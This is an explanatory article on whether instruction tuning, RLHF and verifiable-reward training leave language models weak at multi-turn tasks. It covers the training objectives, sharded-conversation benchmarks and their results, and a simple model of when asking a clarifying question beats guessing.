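# Do instruction tuning, RLHF and verifiable-reward training leave language models poor at interactive, dynamic tasks?

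## What do these training methods reward, and what makes a task interactive?

A large language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Three methods have dominated this stage. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards replies that people prefer, and verifiable-reward training (RLVR) rewards answers that pass a program's check.

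Instruction tuning, RLHF and verifiable-reward training usually train a model on one complete prompt and one reply at a time. But many of the tasks people want language models to do are interactive, meaning that what the model does at one step changes what it sees at the next. Examples include negotiations, tutoring sessions, word games and long exchanges with a vague customer. Researchers disagree about whether training on single replies leaves models poor at these tasks. The answer depends on exactly what each method rewards.

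### One prompt through three kinds of training

A base model may not answer a request such as "help me plan a dinner". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, cures this with examples. A person, or nowadays more often a stronger model, writes a good reply to the dinner prompt, perhaps a three-course menu with a shopping list. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more probable, by reducing the loss

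$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example reply, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token. The sum covers only the reply because developers mask out the prompt, as Lambert explains, so the model is trained to produce the assistant's text but never the user's. It also never has to continue from its own output, because every earlier token in the sum comes from the example.

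The content of the training examples matters as much as the formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the instruction-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI told the contractors to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Given a request as vague as the dinner prompt, they would probably have guessed what the user wanted or skipped it.

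RLHF needs comparisons rather than model answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine replies to the same prompt and had them rank the replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that fits the rankings. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

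The left side is the probability that a judge prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one menu scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that judges will choose it 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%.

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes its own replies to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and training pushes it towards high scores:

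$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the instruction-tuned model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over replies has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can start producing text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. The method worked very well on single prompts. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion.

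A popular shortcut drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and $Z(x)$ cancels when two replies to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

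$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the model in training gives reply $y$ to the probability the starting model gives it. The average runs over a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO) is even more static than RLHF, since the model produces nothing during training.

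The dinner prompt is a poor fit for RLVR because no program can check whether an evening was pleasant. A developer would have to replace it with a question like "A recipe for four uses 600 grams of rice; how much for seven?" and compare the model's final answer with 1,050. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests check the output instead. The model usually writes a long chain of reasoning first, but the reward depends only on the result.

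Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way of turning such rewards into updates. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation within the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the former more likely and those of the latter less so, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model; the pass-or-fail version appears in later work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting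 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). With a single reward per answer, every token in it gets the same advantage, including a clever step in an answer that later went wrong.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) lists meal planning among the open-ended tasks to which reasoning learned through RLVR carries over poorly. It reports that open models trained on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of varied user queries. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen then kept the long reasoning but trained on everyday prompts, with a reward model in place of the correctness check. This scored three to seven points higher on chat benchmarks than matched RLHF without reasoning. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward a good meal plan, but this training still scored one reply per prompt, so the results don't show whether the reasoning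 would carry over to conversations of many turns.

### What makes a task interactive

The standard formal description of an interactive task is the partially observable Markov decision process, and the dinner example fits it well. The state $s_t$ is everything relevant that is true at turn $t$, including the budget, the guests' allergies and what the host can cook. The model does not see the state. It gets an observation $o_t$, here the user's latest message, and takes an action $a_t$, such as asking a question, proposing a menu or searching for recipes. The state may then change, and a reward may follow. Because one message reveals little of the state, the model has to act on the whole history, which *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines as every observation and action so far, ending with the newest observation.

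This framework has one decision-maker and treats everyone else as part of the environment. That works for a cooperative user with fixed wishes, but it fits less well when the host sends the model to haggle with a caterer, who has his own aims and adjusts to what the model does. For several interacting agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points to the Markov game, in which what happens next depends on everyone's actions and each player has a separate reward.

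Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set the two kinds of training problem side by side. Conventional preference training is a decision process with a single step: the prompt is the only state, the reply ends the episode, and the aim is to maximise the average of $r(x,y)$. An agent's problem runs over many steps, and the aim becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big].$$

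Here $R_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and results in one interaction. They assume that only structured actions, such as tool calls, can change the environment, and that plain text cannot. This is reasonable for a coding agent but fits conversation poorly. In a negotiation, for example, an opening offer is plain text, and a bad one can affect the rest of the exchange.

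An invented example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose a model's menu suits the guests 60% of the time if it guesses without asking about diets, and 95% of the time if it asks one question first, with 0.05 deducted for the user's irritation at the extra message. Over the whole conversation, with no discounting, asking is worth 0.90 and guessing 0.60. If only the first reply is scored, by whether it contains a usable menu, guessing is still worth 0.60 but asking is worth nothing.

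The one-step setup can still reward asking the question. If a contractor thinks ahead and ranks the question above the menu, the reward model will learn that preference. But the contractor has to judge the value of asking by guessing how the conversation would go, because it never takes place.

Putting conversations into the training data does not by itself make training interactive. Lambert describes two common ways to instruction-tune on a dialogue, which compute the loss on either the assistant's last message or all of its messages. In both, the user's messages are fixed in advance, whatever the model would have written. Each reply is therefore a one-step problem with the earlier conversation as its prompt, even in a ten-turn dialogue.

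These methods are not inherently limited to single replies. In the 2017 work that Lambert treats as the main source of RLHF, people compared stretches of play by agents in Atari games. GRPO needs only a group of attempts and a score for each. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to trajectories in which a model calls tools while solving mathematics problems, and *AgentGym-RL* (2025) lets a model act for many turns before the environment returns one reward for all of them. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, chose what they call a "bandit environment", which presents a prompt, scores the reply and ends the episode.

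That choice has practical advantages. A one-step episode needs only a list of prompts, while a longer one needs something to respond to the model, such as a game engine, a live person or a user simulator (a program that plays the human). Longer episodes also make credit assignment harder, which means working out which earlier moves led to the result. If a dinner conversation fails at turn seven and the only reward comes at the end, plain GRPO penalizes the good question at turn one as well as the later mistake.

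### Three things that "multi-turn" can mean

Researchers use the word "interactive" for situations that make quite different demands. A user may ask a series of independent questions, such as a request for a dinner menu, then for the capital of Peru, then for help with a spreadsheet. A model that can answer each one well on its own only has to avoid getting distracted by the others.

A user may also have one task but reveal it gradually. They might ask for help planning a dinner, then add that it is for six people, that one of them is vegan, and that it must come to less than 80 euros. The requirements are fixed from the start, and the difficulty for the model is to wait for them or revise its answer as they arrive. Sharded conversations test this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces that a simulated user reveals one at a time. Researchers can then compare the model's performance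 with its performance when given the whole instruction at once. If the pieces arrive regardless of what the model says, the test measures how well it handles late information but gives little evidence of whether it would have sought that information itself.

In a third case, the model plays against or alongside another agent. The caterer will not disclose the lowest price he would accept, so the model has to infer it from his behaviour. The model's own offers affect both that behaviour and the deal. Nobody could state the whole task at the start, because part of it depends on how the caterer responds.

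### A strong and a weak form of the thesis

The thesis has a strong form, that static training makes a model worse at interactive tasks than it was before post-training, and a weak form, that static training merely fails to build the skill. The weak form can hold even if a model improves at interaction with every stage of training, as long as it is still far worse than direct practice would have made it.

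The exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used shows how either could happen. For a given prompt, RLHF multiplies the odds of a particular question against a particular finished answer by $\exp\big((r_{\text{ask}} - r_{\text{answer}})/\beta\big)$. If the reward model scores the question one point lower than the answer and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds fall to about a seventh of what they were, which is damage in the strong sense. If the two score the same, the odds don't change, and the model asks as often as it did before. Real training only approaches this solution, and what a model learns on one prompt affects its behavior on others in ways the formula does not cover. Still, under this formula, the strong form depends on how reward models score questions, which can be checked.

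The two forms also need different evidence. Testing the strong form requires comparing the same model before and after a training stage, on the same interactive task. Comparisons between later stages are more informative than those starting from the base model, which may answer a question with more questions and fail a game simply because it doesn't follow the rules. Testing the weak form requires comparing two copies of one model, one given further static training and the other a similar amount of interactive practice.

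A low score on a long task is not enough to establish that a model is weak at interaction, or that static training made it so. A model that handles each turn correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets through ten turns without a mistake only about 60% of the time, even if it has no particular weakness at interaction. Many of the newest models have also been trained as tool-using agents, so their failures can't automatically be attributed to the static part of their training.

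## How much accuracy is lost when a task arrives over several turns?

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored 39% lower on average when instructions were split over several turns ("sharded") than when the same instructions were given whole. Newer models seem to lose somewhat less, and the loss varies a great deal with the task.

### Splitting an instruction into pieces

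In one of the tasks, a school mathematics problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The original version gives all these facts together and asks for his profit. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value, each in a later message, so a model that answers after the first message has to make up those numbers.

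To prepare the splits, Laban and colleagues used a language model to cut each instruction into segments with one piece of information each, and dropped instructions with fewer than three segments. The model then rewrote the segments as remarks a user might make. The overall goal came first, and the rest could come in any order. To check that no information had been lost, they ran three versions of every instruction ten times each: the original, the rewritten segments joined in one message, and the joined segments in shuffled order. They kept an instruction only if both joined versions scored at least 80% as well as the original. Finally, two authors reviewed every instruction by hand. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks.

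The main experiment has three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it gets the instruction rewritten as a bulleted list of pieces, again in one message. In SHARDED, it gets at most one of those pieces per turn. Comparing FULL with CONCAT shows how much accuracy is lost to the new wording, and comparing CONCAT with SHARDED shows how much is lost by spreading the information over several turns.

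GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulates the user in four of the tasks. It receives the list of pieces and the conversation so far, with instructions to act like someone lazy and in a hurry. If the model under test asks a relevant question, the simulated user answers with the matching piece. But it usually reveals a piece even without one, so a good question mainly changes the order in which the facts arrive. The test therefore rewards waiting and revising much more than asking. In the other two tasks, writing a table caption and a summary, new material arrives on a fixed schedule and the model has to update its text every turn.

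The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, and the model gets credit for its best answer. This favours SHARDED, where a model may get several attempts, over FULL, where it gets one. The model receives no warning that the request is incomplete. Laban and colleagues also read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them free of significant simulation errors.

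### How big is the drop?

They tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the best available in early 2025. With ten runs of every instruction in every condition, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. Averaging the published scores over the models gives these figures:

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
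| Database | an SQL query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | calls to a program's functions | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | a number | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | a table caption | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | a summary with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The first four tasks are pass-or-fail, and the last two use graded scores. Two models could not fit the summary task in their context. Scores fell from FULL to SHARDED in 87 of the remaining 88 model-task pairs and rose by 0.2 points in the other (Cohere's Command A on captions).

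Rewording explains little of this loss, because CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. That figure is slightly inflated, since the 80% filter had already removed instructions whose scores fell sharply when reworded. But the filter can't explain a gap as large as the one between CONCAT and SHARDED.

The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%, well below the headline 39%. Those levels also don't match the results table. The averages above work out at about 66 for FULL and 39 for SHARDED over all six tasks, and at 84 and 49 over the four pass-or-fail tasks. The introduction's drop of 25 points is about right for the six tasks, but its starting level is too high.

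The 39% is the average of each model's relative loss on each task, so a small drop from a low score can count for more than a larger drop from a high one. Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries counts as an 86% loss, while GPT-4.1's drop from 96.6 to 72.6 on code counts as 25%.

Strong single-turn performance did little to prevent losses over several turns. Average losses ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2 13B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, the two strongest models in FULL, lost 36% and 38%. Long reasoning did not help either, as the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were on average a third longer than those of the other models, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions that later confuse the model.

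A further experiment tested whether accuracy still falls when each turn reveals more than one small fact. It took 31 instructions with eight pieces each, merged the pieces into fewer, larger ones, and ran them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Much of the drop appeared with only two turns. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score, roughly its second-worst run out of ten, fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight. These instructions were more complex than the average one in the main experiment, so splitting an ordinary request over two turns may lower scores less.

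Splitting the request did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini on a seventh task, translation. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time and asked each time for an English translation of everything so far. New sentences don't require changes to the earlier translation, so the model can translate each pair separately. A new condition on a database query, by contrast, can change the whole query. Laban and colleagues therefore expect splitting to reduce accuracy mainly when the model has to write something, the request has several parts, and each part affects the entire answer.

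### Is the problem really unreliability?

Laban and colleagues argue that models mostly keep their ability in conversation and lose their consistency. They base this on three measures. Suppose a model tries one instruction $N$ times and gets scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100. Then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = Q_{90}(S), \qquad U = Q_{90}(S) - Q_{10}(S),$$

where $Q_{90}$ and $Q_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. $P$ is mean performance. They call $A$ aptitude, because it is close to the best the model can do, and $U$ unreliability, because it is the gap between good and bad runs. From FULL to SHARDED, average aptitude fell by about 15%, from 76 to 65. Average unreliability rose by 112%, from 23.5 to 49.9.

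On a pass-or-fail task with ten runs, a small change in the number of passes can change unreliability sharply. If a model passes nine times, its sorted scores are one 0 followed by nine 100s. Under linear interpolation, the usual default in statistical software, the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, which makes it 90. The 90th percentile is 100, so unreliability is 10. If a model passes seven times, its three lowest scores are all 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability is 100.

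| Passes out of 10 | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So unreliability works almost like a switch. It is near zero when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and 100 everywhere in between. The paper's appendix applies the measure in just this way. In one invented case, nine instructions out of ten have six or seven passes each, and the appendix gives a total unreliability of 90. (Another case there has five mixed instructions out of ten, which should give 50, though the appendix prints 60.)

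A modest fall in accuracy can therefore produce a large rise in unreliability. If every run passes independently with probability 95%, expected unreliability is about 12. If the probability drops to 80%, it is about 65. Unreliability rises more than fivefold when mean accuracy falls by 15 points, even though only the failure rate has changed.

Lower scores probably account for much of the 112% rise in unreliability. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, averaged 43 across the six tasks with an unreliability of 49 when it received the whole instruction at once (FULL). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, averaged 47 with an unreliability of 50 when the instruction was split over several turns (SHARDED). The two were about equally unreliable at similar scores, even though only Gemini received the instruction in pieces. This is a rough comparison between different models, but it suggests that lower scores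 and greater unreliability go together.

The small fall in aptitude also partly reflects how aptitude is calculated. A model that goes from ten passes in ten tries to two on some instruction loses 80 points of mean performance but no aptitude. The aptitude scores do show that models often succeed at least twice in ten tries, so they can sometimes finish these tasks in conversation, whatever makes them fail the rest of the time.

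An experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, gives better evidence of a special problem with reliability. Laban and colleagues ran 40 instructions 20 times each at several temperatures. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, which is almost perfect consistency. In split conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was zero too. Even at zero, small numerical differences in the hardware can occasionally change a word. This rarely matters in a single reply, but a different word in the first turn can change the rest of the conversation.

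### Why do models go wrong?

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and proposed four.

The first is answering too early. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations had an average score of 31 when the model made its first attempt in the opening fifth and 64 when it did so in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the second case. The other four tasks allowed no such comparison because models nearly always answered on the first turn. But this is only a correlation, and part of it may come from the rules of the test. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so if one counts only the turns that took place, any first attempt that succeeds falls in the last fifth.

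Models also build on their own bad answers. A model that guesses at a missing detail often keeps the guess after the user supplies the real one, and its answers get longer with each attempt. Even correct final programs were 27% longer on average in SHARDED than in FULL. In one conversation, Llama 3.1 8B had to add up the calories in a man's pastries. It invented four kinds of pastry before the user had named any, kept them for several turns, and finally reported only the calories in the muffins.

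The summary task gives evidence for the third proposed cause, neglect of the middle of the conversation. New documents arrive every turn, and citations show which ones the model used. In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from turn one, but only 8% each to those from turns two and three. The fourth proposed cause is wordiness. For the same model and instruction, runs with shorter replies scored better on five of the six tasks. On code, the fifth of runs with the shortest replies averaged 55, and the fifth with the longest averaged 43. This is again a correlation, and a model may well write more because it has already gone wrong.

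Two attempted remedies give a cleaner test of how much the earlier conversation hurts. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces with every new one. RECAP runs an ordinary SHARDED conversation and then adds a final message that tells the model its answers were wrong and restates everything. Over the four pass-or-fail tasks, the scores were:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
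|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The last message of a RECAP conversation gives the model the same list of requirements as CONCAT does, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the user has just repeated every requirement. The most likely cause is the rest of the conversation, including the model's own failed attempts. RECAP is also unrealistic, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

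Warning the model helped even less. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by about one point. They advise users to have the model list all the requirements, then paste that list into a new conversation.

### Newer models and users who change their minds

All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some newer models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

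The improvement from 39% to 33% may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures may use different baselines. The original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL, while The Decoder describes the new comparison as one between SHARDED and CONCAT. In the original results, SHARDED scores were about 36% below CONCAT scores. If the 33% also uses CONCAT as its baseline, the average loss shrank by about three percentage points rather than six.

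Besides revealing facts slowly, real users correct themselves and move on to other requests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models on all three kinds of change. A user who has asked for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan (a reveal), change the city to Brooklyn (a revision), or ask the model to book a table (a switch).

They built these conversations backwards from ordinary benchmark problems. By the last turn, the user's request is always equivalent to the original problem, so the benchmark's own checker can score the final answer. A language model generates the history, such as a wrong number for the user to correct later or a related question for the user to ask first. The user's messages follow a script, which for most tasks doesn't depend on the tested model's replies. In the main experiment, each kind of change happens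 twice, so a conversation can have up to seven turns.

The test covers four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), BIRD-SQL (database queries), BrowseComp+ (searching documents for obscure facts) and SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real problems in Python projects). These are the scores of five of the nine models, first on the original problem and then at the end of the changing conversation. The number of problems is in brackets.

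| Model | GSM8K (200) | BIRD-SQL (100) | BrowseComp+ (100) | SWE-Bench Verified (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

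GPT 5.5 lost 18.5 points on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, solving 198 in the original form and 161 in the changing one. That gap is far too large to be chance. On professional software work it lost 6 points, but that test had only 50 problems, so the loss is three problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2-point loss is a single problem. Neither software loss is distinguishable from chance, so the results are compatible with no loss for the best models, and also with a loss of ten points or more.

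GPT 5.1 scored zero on the software tasks after running out of tool calls, which are single commands such as searching a file or running a test. Tack and colleagues limited it to 100 calls per turn, and it used under 4% of its calls to run or edit code and nearly all the rest to look through files. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they tended to reach the lower limit, and DeepSeek then lost no accuracy. An agent that reads files until it runs out of calls has failed, but a higher limit might have changed the result, so these zeros are a poor measure of how well a model follows a changing request.

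When Tack and colleagues tested each kind of change separately on GSM8K, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99 to 96 with two reveals, to 97 with two revisions and to 87.5 with two switches. Gradual disclosure, which lowered scores sharply in the 2025 experiments, thus had very little effect on this model in school mathematics, although the newer tests also used fewer turns and a different kind of user. On BrowseComp+, however, two reveals alone lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 46, which is below its score with all three kinds of change together.

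Extra turns alone didn't lower accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 on four-turn GSM8K conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5 when the user repeated earlier messages to stretch the conversation to seven turns. With seven turns and two changes of each kind, it scored 82.0. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of multi-turn failure, that every extra turn adds another chance of a mistake.

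Extra reasoning made almost no difference here either. GPT 5.1 scored 83 on the changing GSM8K conversations without it and 82 with it. But reminding GPT 5.5 exactly what the user currently wanted raised its score on BIRD-SQL conversations with switches from 65 to 75, compared with 80 on the original problems. In that case, most of the loss came from failing to work out the current request, and a smaller part from trouble acting on it with a cluttered history.

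The GSM8K figures may be unreliable. Nine quite different models all scored between 73.5 and 83, as one would expect if some of the generated conversations were too ambiguous for anyone to solve reliably. Tack and colleagues used GPT 5.1 to screen the conversations, but scores from human solvers would be better evidence.

### Rewording or delivery?

In the original experiments, rewording a task lowered accuracy by about 2 or 3 points on average, and delivering it over several turns lowered accuracy by about 24. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a very different split for question answering. They applied the same three conditions to 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They tested ten models in 1.5 million conversations. In most of these, the model used a retriever, a search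 system that fetches documents for it to read before it answers.

They scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The total loss then divides neatly:

$$\text{FULL} - \text{SHARDED} = (\text{FULL} - \text{CONCAT}) + (\text{CONCAT} - \text{SHARDED}).$$

The first bracket is the loss from rewording the task, and the second is the loss from delivering it over several turns. A negative loss is a gain. The results below are for searches that use all the user's messages so far.

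| Retriever | FULL | Loss from rewording | Loss from delivery | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven | 43.6 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

With a retriever, the average loss comes entirely from rewording the question. Chatty phrasing makes searches worse, especially keyword search, which finds 19% of the relevant passages in CONCAT against 46% in FULL. Spreading the question over several turns then helps a little, because the system searches again at each turn. But HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out the names in a question before it searches, so rewording hardly affects it, and most of its loss comes from spreading the question over several turns.

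Conversation does lower accuracy in a way the averages don't show, though. Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which the system had found every relevant passage in both FULL and SHARDED. The SHARDED answers still scored 11.6 points lower because the model failed to put the facts together. Repeated searching makes up for this loss in the overall figures.

Without a retriever, spreading the question over several turns lowered the score by only 1.5 points, or about 7% of the FULL score. This is far less than in the earlier experiments, possibly because the answer is usually a name or a date. A model that guessed wrong in turn two can give another name in turn four, whereas a model that wrote the wrong program has to find and remove its own mistaken assumptions. The loss may also be smaller because question answering scores are lower to begin with and the model again gets credit for its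 best attempt.

Unreliability rose here as well, from 13.4 to 19.7, a 47% increase. F1 gives partial credit, so this figure is less affected by all-or-nothing scoring, but Handa and Azad ran each question only five times. RECAP and SNOWBALL could restore the full single-turn score for retrievers that first extract names or keywords, but only part of it for the others.

The loss differed a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both FULL and SHARDED, but still lost 5.4 points on average when it used a retriever. Gemma-4-31B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, lost 0.7 points on average, though its results became more variable from run to run. An instruction-tuned model can therefore have almost no average loss on this kind of conversation.

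### What about training?

The main comparisons in these studies test the same finished model on two versions of a task. None varies how the model was trained, so they can establish that a gap exists but are poorly suited to finding its cause. The models differ in training, but also in size, data and maker. If OLMo 2 loses half its score and Llama 4 Scout a third, any of these differences could be the reason. Tack and colleagues conjecture that models have mostly learned to use whatever context they get, whereas a changing conversation requires them to discard some of it.

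Their appendix does contain one small training experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for fewer than 50 steps on changing conversations made from GSM8K problems. Its score rose from 64 to 76 on such conversations and from 94 to 95 on the original problems. So a little practice can remove part of the gap, at least on conversations of the same type. But they didn't train a second copy of the model for as many steps on the original problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practising conversation and how much from practising mathematics.

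## Do instruction tuning and RLHF make models answer when they should ask?

Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before the user had supplied the necessary facts. A common explanation is the way developers score replies. If raters compare single replies, a finished answer can look better than a question, even when asking would have led to a better result. Experiments on small open models give this explanation some support. Preference training made one model ask fewer follow-up questions, but any effect on questions that clear up a misunderstanding was too small to detect.

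### When a question is worth its cost

In the earlier dinner example, asking about diets was the better choice over the whole conversation but earned nothing when only the first reply counted. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that a guess fits what the user wants, $q$ the chance of success after asking, and $c$ the cost of the extra turn, in the same units as success. Guessing is then worth $p$ and asking $q - c$, so asking is better when

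$$p < q - c.$$

With $p = 0.4$, $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, guessing is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.8. A rater who scores only the first reply and gives questions a score of zero would still favour the guess.

Real raters may give a question partial credit. Call this credit $v$. Scoring the first reply now favours the question when $v$ is greater than $p$. The table gives the choice that earns more, for three values of $p$:

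| Scoring | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, $v = 0$ | guess | guess | guess |
| First reply, $v = 0.3$ | guess | guess | guess |
| First reply, $v = 0.5$ | ask | guess | guess |
| First reply, $v = 0.8$ | ask | ask | guess |
| Whole conversation | ask | ask | guess |

A credit of 0.8 gives the right choice in all three columns only because it equals $q - c$ for this question. A useless question, such as one about the colour of the napkins, would leave the chance of success at 0.4 and still use up a turn, so it is worth 0.3. With a fixed credit of 0.8, it would still score higher than guessing.

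Raters can misjudge the guess too. A rater who sees only the request can't know that one guest is vegan, so a plausible menu may score close to 1 instead of 0.4. Asking a question would then score lower than guessing, even if raters gave questions generous credit.

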